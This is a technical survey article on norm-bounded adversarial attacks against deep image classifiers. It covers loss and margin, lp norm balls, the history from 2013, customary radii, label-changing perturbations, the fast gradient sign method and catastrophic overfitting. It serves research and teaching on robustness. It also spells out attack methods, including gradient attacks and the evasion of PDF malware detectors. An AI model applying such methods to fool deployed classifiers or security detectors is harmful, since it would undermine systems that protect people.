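# Norm-bounded adversarial attacks on deep classifiers

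## The classifier, the perturbation and the two forms of the attack

A norm-bounded adversarial attack is a search for a small change that makes a trained classifier misclassify an input, usually a photograph. The attacker may change the pixel values in any pattern, but a fixed limit on the size of the change keeps it too small to matter to a person. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and since 2013 they have found such pictures for many ordinary image classifiers.

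Adversarial examples are worth looking for both for security and because random testing is a poor guide to the worst case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly.

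### From pixels to a loss

A classifier is a function whose input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel in a grey image and three per pixel in a colour image. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so $d = 784$. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels, so $d = 3{,}072$. The classifier outputs a list of scores $z(x)$, called logits, with one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

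Softmax, the usual last step, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax ranks the classes in the same order as their scores, so it never changes the classifier's answer. Training also needs a single number that measures how bad an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the true label. The loss is near zero when the true class has almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

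The margin is a blunter quantity. It is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit,

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x),$$

and a negative margin is an error. Say a three-class model gives a picture of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. The margin is 2, the cat's probability is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Someone alters the picture slightly and the logits become 2.5, 3 and 1. Now the margin is −0.5, the loss is about 1.05 and the answer is dog.

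Loss and margin usually move together, but not always. With ten classes, a model can classify an input correctly at a loss of 1.5, by giving the true class 22% probability and spreading the rest thinly over the other nine. It can also misclassify an input at a loss of 1.0, by giving the true class 37% and another class 40%. The point of highest loss in a region may therefore be classified correctly even when the region contains a misclassified point.

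The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) present an attack as the reverse of training. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on fixed pictures, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient for both, with respect to the weights in training and the input in an attack. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has $d$ entries, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. These rates hold only very close to $x$, which causes most of the difficulty of attacking.

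### The size of a perturbation

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, itself a list of $d$ numbers, and the input becomes $x + \delta$. A norm gives $\delta$ a size. The general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with $l_0$ and $l_\infty$ as the two extremes. For a perturbation of only three coordinates, $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4)$, the four versions in common use come out as follows.

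| Norm | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $l_0$ | number of coordinates changed | 2 |
| $l_1$ | total change | 0.7 |
| $l_2$ | Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| $l_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.4 |

Strictly, $l_0$ is not a norm, because doubling every entry of a vector leaves its $l_0$ value unchanged. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measure $l_0$ on colour images by counting a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, which gives a smaller number than counting every changed coordinate.

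The $l_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is the set of inputs whose difference from $x$ has $l_p$ norm at most $\varepsilon$. The $l_\infty$ ball is a cube, so every coordinate can change by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time, whereas the $l_2$ ball is round, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Using a norm bound assumes that every input in the ball has the same true class as $x$, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, take their radii from earlier work with that in mind.

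The perturbed input must also be a valid image, so every coordinate of $x + \delta$ must stay in $[0,1]$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 0.031, a pixel at 0.99 can fall by 0.031 but rise by only 0.01. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli mention that an attacker can also use such limits to keep the background unchanged, by setting the lower and upper limits of each background pixel to its current value.

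### Two problems

A fixed-radius attack takes the ball as given and looks for the worst point in it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

A minimum-norm attack takes the error as given and looks for the nearest one:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0,\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

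An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem would also settle the fixed-radius problem at every radius. If the nearest error lies at distance $r$ from an image, a ball around that image contains an error if its radius is larger than $r$, but not if it is smaller. The values of $r$ for all test images therefore give the whole robustness curve, which plots accuracy under attack against the radius. A fixed-radius attack yields one point of that curve per run, though the attacker can repeat it at other radii and approximate $r$ by binary search.

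Biggio and Roli nevertheless think that people use minimum-norm attacks too readily. The distance to the nearest error is a good measure of a model's sensitivity. But an attacker who can perturb the input up to a given limit would use the full limit to cause the most confident mistake possible, so for security tests they prefer fixed-radius attacks at increasing radii. Their objective is the negative of the margin, which avoids the disagreement between loss and margin described above.

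Nobody can solve either problem exactly for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact worst-case accuracy over $l_p$ balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means no known algorithm solves every case in manageable time as the problem grows. Attackers use local search instead, usually by following the gradient.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

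Any wrong answer counts as success under both formulas, so the attack is untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong class $t$ and lowers the loss computed with $t$ as the label instead of raising the loss for $y$. Sometimes only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where passing a malicious program off as harmless is useful and the reverse probably is not. Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. They regard an untargeted attack as a shortcut for trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original input.

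Attacks also differ in the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. In a query attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may be a full list of scores or just the top label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and uses it on the target model. Many papers call both query and transfer attacks "black-box". Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, reserve "grey-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. Attackers rarely know nothing about the model. As Biggio and Roli observe, anyone attacking an image model knows that its inputs are pixels and, if it classifies animals, that it was trained on pictures of animals.

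Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access when testing a defence. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Assuming white-box access also makes practical sense, because a model that withstands every white-box attack will withstand attackers who see less, while the converse does not hold.

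### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that input, since anyone can run it on $x + \delta$, measure $\delta$ and confirm the error, however $\delta$ was found. If an attack fails, the classifier may still be vulnerable there unless the search covered the whole ball, which is infeasible for images. If each colour value has 256 levels, an $l_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 allows 17 values per coordinate, or somewhat fewer near black or white. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the ball contains up to $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$.

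Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack, is therefore an upper bound on its true worst-case accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that if an attack succeeds on a fraction $E$ of the inputs, at most $1 - E$ of them can be robust. A weak attack gives a bound that is correct but too high to be useful. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. They warn that attacks very often fail because the person running them made a correctable mistake.

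Certification is a proof that the ball around a given input contains no errors. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certification methods, explains that the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on true worst-case accuracy. The true figure therefore lies between this share and the robust accuracy.

Adversarial training tries to raise a model's true accuracy under attack by training it on perturbed inputs that are recomputed as the model changes. The attacker chooses perturbations that maximise the loss, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to minimise that maximum loss.

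### The two papers of 2013

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied how a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Two groups later independently refuted the idea, which had spread in the meantime, that nonlinear models might be safer. Each group studied a different one of the two problems.

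Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) came to the subject from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online four years later. Their procedure lowers the classifier's score for the malicious class by gradient descent. Whenever the input moves outside a fixed radius around the original, the procedure projects it back to the edge. They wanted confident errors because a defender can stop an input that has barely crossed the boundary by shifting the decision threshold a little.

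They first tried it on a linear support vector machine, an older type of classifier with a flat boundary between two classes, trained on 100 MNIST digits. With an $l_1$ limit of 5,000 grey levels over the whole image, the procedure altered a 3 so that the model classified it as a 7, although it hardly looked like a 7. The main test was on detectors of malicious PDF files that worked by counting keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file. When the linear detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade it almost every time.

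Neural networks were vulnerable, but they seemed much tougher because their output was nearly flat over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards regions where harmless files cluster, far more of the malicious files got past the networks.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had no attacker in mind. By Biggio and Roli's account they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and they expected that the smallest change of label would require a visible change to the background or to the object. Their problem was the minimum-norm one, with a target class $t$: minimise $\|\delta\|_2$ while the network answers $t$ and the pixels stay in range. Since they could not solve it exactly, they minimised a weighted sum,

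$$c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\, t),$$

with a standard optimiser called L-BFGS, and searched over the weight $c$ for a close image with the wanted label.

The changes were almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every sample they tried, on several MNIST networks, on AlexNet (which won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest) and on a network of about a billion weights trained on YouTube images. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, on a scale where 1 is the distance from black to white.

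On an MNIST network with two hidden layers, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.063 per pixel, an $l_2$ norm of about 1.8, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Networks other than the one used to create the adversarial images also misclassified many of them.

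Depth did not cause the weakness to adversarial examples. An average distortion of 0.062 made a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassify every input, and 0.058 did the same to a network with two hidden layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that people still often thought the weakness was specific to deep networks.

Ordinary training still gives no protection. The last row of the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up by Croce and colleagues, lists a normally trained network. It correctly classifies 94.78% of unmodified test images, but 0.0% when the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255.

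## Choosing the norm and the radius

Anyone who attacks or tests a classifier first has to choose a norm and a radius. The assumption that every input in the ball has the same true class depends on this choice being a good one.

Each norm permits a different kind of change to the image. Changes within an $l_\infty$ bound tend to look like faint grain or discolouration. Under an $l_0$ bound, the few altered pixels can take any colour, so they look like specks. An $l_1$ bound also allows a few strong changes. With an $l_2$ bound, the attacker can change the whole image faintly or part of it more visibly. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model robust to dense perturbations ($l_2$ and $l_\infty$) might be much weaker against sparse ones ($l_0$ and $l_1$).

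None of these norms depends on where the changes are, so shuffling the entries of $\delta$ does not change its norm, although one arrangement may look like noise and another like a drawn line.

### The customary radii

The table gives the usual radii for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, where $d = 150{,}528$ at the common image size of 224 by 224 pixels. The last two columns are in brightness levels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

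| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Most that one value can change | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $l_\infty$ | 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | $l_2$ | 0.5 | 127 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | $l_1$ | 12 | 255 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | $l_\infty$ | 4/255 | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | $l_2$ | 3.0 | 255 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | $l_1$ | 40 | 255 | 0.07 |

The $l_2$ and $l_1$ norms sum over coordinates, and an ImageNet image has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image. If the change is spread evenly, an $l_2$ radius of 3.0 on ImageNet therefore allows slightly less change per coordinate than a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

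*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) traces the 8/255 standard to a 2017 paper on adversarial training by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues. Using the same radius as earlier papers keeps results comparable, but the exact figures are conventions. Scionis and colleagues call the single radius used in current benchmarks arbitrary, partly because model rankings change with the radius.

### From one norm to another

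For any perturbation with $d$ coordinates,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The three norms are equal when only one coordinate changes and furthest apart when every coordinate changes by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces an $l_2$ norm of about $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 = 1.74$ and an $l_1$ norm of about $3{,}072 \times 8/255 = 96.4$. These are more than three times the customary $l_2$ radius and eight times the customary $l_1$ radius.

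However, the $l_\infty$ ball does not contain the other two. An $l_2$ radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by 0.5, which is 16 times the $l_\infty$ limit, and an $l_1$ radius of 12 allows four pixels to go from black to white. A guarantee in one norm therefore implies only a weak guarantee in another. A model that withstands every $l_\infty$ change up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand $l_2$ changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual radius.

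A classifier can be robust in one norm and weak in another, as two artificial examples show. The first classifier labels an image "bright" if one particular colour value is above 0.5, and in this image that value is 0.6. No $l_\infty$ change of 8/255 can alter the label, but lowering that single value by just over 0.1 does, and this change lies well inside the customary $l_2$ and $l_1$ balls. The second classifier labels an image "bright" if the average of all 3,072 values is above 0.5, and here the average is 0.52. Lowering every value by slightly more than 0.02 alters the label and stays within the $l_\infty$ limit. Any change that alters this label has an $l_2$ norm of at least 1.1 and an $l_1$ norm of at least 61, so the second classifier is robust within the customary $l_2$ and $l_1$ balls.

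Tests on trained networks also find large differences between attacks. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and the worst-case robustness of leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several norms. Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing against the worst attack for each model. However, *Adversarial examples and where to find them* compares robustness curves and finds $l_\infty$ bounds "surprisingly effective" at improving robustness in the other norms.

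### When the true label changes

A larger radius makes a test harder, but if the radius is too large, the ball will contain images of other classes. Goodfellow (2018) uses this danger to argue for $l_\infty$ in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Excluding the 1s, because many look like 7s, MNIST contains a 3 that differs from a 7 in only 63 pixels, and a 7 at an $l_2$ distance of 3.21 from a 9. Noise that shifts all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an $l_2$ norm of 8.4, yet a person can still read the digit. The noisy copy is therefore further from the original in $l_2$ than a different digit can be. In $l_\infty$, the noisy copy is 0.3 from the original and the other digits are about 1.0 away, which matches the order a person would expect.

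That comparison covers only digits in the dataset, which may not include the nearest picture that a person would read differently. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for such pictures in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each input, they define $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true label. If a model is robust at a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it must give the old answer on a picture whose true label has changed. They call that picture an invariance-based adversarial example. A radius below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ avoids this problem, but larger changes that don't alter the true label may still fool the model. A better distance measure would be hard to find, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always ranks same-class pictures as closer is as hard as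 solving the classification task itself.

Their attack searches the training set for digits of other classes, rotates and shifts them slightly, and moves the original towards the closest one as far as the norm bound allows. They made 100 altered digits this way for each norm and another 50 by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, the automated attack succeeded on 21% of the digits and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the automated attack succeeded on 37% and the hand edits on 88%. The $l_0$ attack succeeded on 55%, changing 26 pixels on average.

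One of the tested models was proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any $l_\infty$ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated pictures at that radius, it gave the original label for 96% but agreed with the human labelers on only 63%. On the hand-made pictures, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but the accuracy it guarantees is measured against the original labels, which no longer fit many of the changed pictures.

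Robust training made this kind of error more common. On the successful pictures at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. There were a few dozen of these pictures at most. Accuracy on normal test digits does not reveal the fault, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened and the in-between shapes do not occur. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that networks also learn dataset-specific clues that survive large perturbations. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, though it has little to do with being an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained this way at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

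Tramèr and colleagues collect similar cases for photographs. An $l_\infty$ change of 16/255 can make an ImageNet cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. These radii are well above the customary ones.

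### The predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found changed labels even at 8/255. They had set out to learn why robust accuracy on such a simple dataset was stuck at about 71%, and whether more computing power would help. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss, which mixes performance on clean and perturbed pictures. For $N$ parameters and $D$ training images of perfect quality, it is

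$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48 .$$

The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains. Across the trained networks, accuracy under attack was close to $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. With $L = 0.48$, accuracy is predicted to level off at 0.898, or about 90%.

That prediction extrapolates far beyond the data. Their best network was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has been the standard test since 2020. A second formula they fitted levels off at a loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same conversion would then put the plateau at about 87%. They estimate that even reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

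To test whether the attacked images themselves caused some of the errors, the researchers took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified after the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the unaltered originals. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect turned the image into one of a different object. The rest showed no clear object.

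If the three colleagues would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%. The agreement with the predicted plateau is suggestive, but three people are a small sample and the assumption about the other images is generous. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Excluding invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%. The gap is still about 17 points, so invalid pictures do not explain why the network does worse than people.

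The 727 pictures are still a lower bound on the number of balls of radius 8/255 that contain an image that no longer fits its original label. The attack searched for network errors, so it may have missed invalid pictures in other balls. The problem is also likely to grow as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which pictures made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily than those made by attacking an ordinary one.

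### Whether the ball describes a real threat

Some researchers object to the $l_p$ ball altogether. Sharif and colleagues argue that it is a poor measure of perceptual similarity, since two pictures can look alike and still be far apart in norm. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of moving a photograph sideways by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, but for most photographs the change is large in every $l_p$ norm. A larger radius does not help, because the larger ball also includes pictures that look obviously different.

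In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid geometric patterns over photographs without limiting the norm of the change. Six people classified more than 93% of the pictures correctly at every pattern strength, but the accuracy of networks that had not trained on such patterns often fell sharply with even the faintest pattern.

Gilmer and colleagues mainly object to the attacker assumed in more than fifty papers on defences, who receives a random test image and can only perturb it slightly. They could not find a real product or service whose attackers would have to work that way. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers do not mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.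 Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, had argued for the $l_\infty$ bound in 2014.

Their criticism is aimed at papers that claim to improve security, and they accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations. For example, Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a measure of progress in machine learning separate from ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can often reduce a model to random guessing even on tasks where it normally beats people.

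The usual argument for the norm ball is that robustness inside it is a minimum requirement, since an attacker who can make any change can also make a tiny one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this robustness necessary but not sufficient, and value it because it lets researchers compare methods numerically. It is not sufficient because, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes, models hardened against $l_\infty$ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts. It is necessary only where every image in the ball has the same correct label, which holds for most but not all CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 8/255.

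Rando and colleagues support their case by comparing norm-bounded attacks with attacks on language models, where an attacker may type anything and people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. They argue that attacks and defences have become harder to evaluate without a bound or a clear measure of success. They also present the opposing view, that researchers knew the norm ball was a simplification and have rightly moved on to real security problems. They reply that a field unable to solve carefully limited problems, including this one, has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

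## Taking one step along the gradient

The loss of a deep network is a complicated function of the pixels, but very close to $x$ it is almost linear. Maximizing a linear function over a ball takes only a little algebra, so the simplest gradient attacks solve that problem and apply the solution to the real network.

### The best step on a flat slope

Write $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$ for the gradient at the original input. For a small perturbation,

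$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, sets the limit:

$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \|\delta\|_p\,\|g\|_q \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

The $l_q$ norm is the dual of the $l_p$ norm. The $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms are duals of each other, and $l_2$ is its own dual. To a first approximation, the best attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

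Some perturbation always reaches this limit. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give it as

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

For $l_\infty$, $q = 1$ and the exponent is zero, so every coordinate moves by the full $\varepsilon$ and only the sign of its gradient matters. For $l_2$, the step is the gradient rescaled to length $\varepsilon$. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and every entry except the largest becomes negligible, so the $l_1$ step changes a single coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$. With $g = (0.6,\ -0.2,\ 0.3)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the three steps are as follows.

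| Bound | Best step | Dual norm of $g$ | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| $l_2$ | (0.086, −0.029, 0.043) | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| $l_1$ | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.06 |

Pixel limits hardly complicate the $l_\infty$ step. Each coordinate has its own allowed interval, so clipping the step at 0 or 1 still maximizes the linear approximation of the loss. The $l_1$ step changes much more, because at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12 it would move a single value by 12, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein (2021) derive the correct step in *Mind the Box*. The attacker pushes coordinates to their limits in decreasing order of gradient magnitude until the budget runs out. For random pixel values, this uses more than 24 coordinates on average.

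### How small changes add up

Take a linear classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight, adds up the results and looks at whether the total is positive. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Ignoring pixel limits, an attacker who shifts every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction moves the score by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

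Each pixel value contributes only 0.0003 to this change. If the attacker picks the directions at random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017. The deliberate attack moves the score about 55 times as far ($\sqrt{3072}$), so no realistic number of random tries would come near it. This fits the earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that much larger random noise did less damage.

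At the usual $l_2$ radius of 0.5, the best attack moves the score by 0.28, and at the $l_1$ radius of 12, by 0.12. The $l_\infty$ attack is the strongest because the weights are spread evenly, as in the earlier example of a classifier that averages all the values. If a single weight of 0.554 replaced them all, the $l_2$ attack would still move the score by 0.28, but the $l_\infty$ attack would move it by only 0.017.

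In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the harm from a gradient step would grow in proportion to the number of pixels, $d$. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that network designers give each weight a smaller starting value when a unit has more inputs, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The harm then grows like $\sqrt{d}$, which they prove for most common architectures before training and observe in experiments after it.

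### The fast gradient sign method

The $l_\infty$ step is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient computation per image, whereas the 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues needed a full optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014 to test their idea that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Many people at the time blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity instead. A classifier should ignore changes smaller than one brightness level, but a weighted sum over thousands of pixels can add them up into something large. Deep networks compute many such sums, and their designers prefer units that behave almost linearly because these make networks easier to train. ReLUs, for example, pass positive values on unchanged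 and output zero otherwise. If the idea was right, a perturbation worked out for a linear model should fool deep networks too.

These are the historical results on undefended models, with MNIST pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, and an RBF unit responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

| Model | Data | $\varepsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
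|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 radius is not comparable with today's 8/255 because the pixel values had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a two-class linear model, and it raised the error of one that classified 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The RBF model was also wrong more than half the time, but with almost no confidence in its wrong answers. Because RBF units are highly nonlinear, this supports the view that linearity makes models vulnerable to adversarial examples.

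FGSM's success does not prove that a network is linear all the way from $x$ to the adversarial example. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced which pieces lie along the path. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the path between them was more nonlinear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but it rules out only the strict version. The loss can still rise roughly as the initial gradient predicts along a path that crosses many pieces, provided that their slopes are similar, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the measured damage. Other explanations of why errors lie so close to the original images do not depend on linearity.

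### Where the loss bends

A better approximation of the loss includes a second-order term:

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

The Hessian $H$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each pixel. Doubling the radius doubles the first-order term but quadruples the second-order term, so a single step becomes less reliable as the radius grows.

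Say the loss is 0.5 at $x$, and a fraction $t$ of the full step changes it by $0.4t - 0.8t^2$. The loss peaks at 0.55 a quarter of the way along and then falls to 0.1, whereas extending the initial slope to the end of the step would give 0.9. The full step therefore increases the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If the loss instead curves upwards throughout the ball, its highest point must lie on the edge, but the gradient at the centre may point to the wrong part of the edge.

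How far the gradient turns during a step is a useful warning sign. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, estimate it for a short step of size $\alpha$ in a direction $v$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients before and after the step,

$$1 - \cos\theta \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2},$$

where $(Hv)_\perp$ is the part of $Hv$ at right angles to $g$. The gradient turns most where the curvature is strong and the gradient itself is short. FGSM is particularly exposed to this, because it gives a coordinate with a tiny gradient the same full-sized push as every other coordinate, and a little curvature is enough to reverse that coordinate's sign.

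The cross-entropy formula accounts for little of the loss's curvature. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) proves that when the logits change by $\Delta z$, the loss exceeds its linear estimate in the logits by at most $\tfrac14\|\Delta z\|_2^2$. Severe curvature must therefore come from how the logits respond to the pixels, which depends on training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

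Models trained to withstand a one-step attack provide the clearest evidence that the attack can fail. Goodfellow and colleagues included FGSM examples in the training of a maxout network and reduced its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%. But low error against the attack used in training doesn't show how the model would do against a stronger one.

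PGD, which repeats small gradient steps and returns to the ball after each, is usually stronger than FGSM but slower. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took about 7,000 seconds with PGD and 2,000 with FGSM. But single-step training can fail in a way that Wong, Rice and Kolter described in 2020, now called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, a moderately robust model starts to classify almost all FGSM examples correctly and almost no PGD examples.

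*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical case. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps that started from a randomly shifted copy of each image, a change intended to prevent catastrophic overfitting. The table gives the network's accuracy when it was most robust and at the end of training, with PGD taking ten steps.

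| | Unmodified images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust point | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% |
| End of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |

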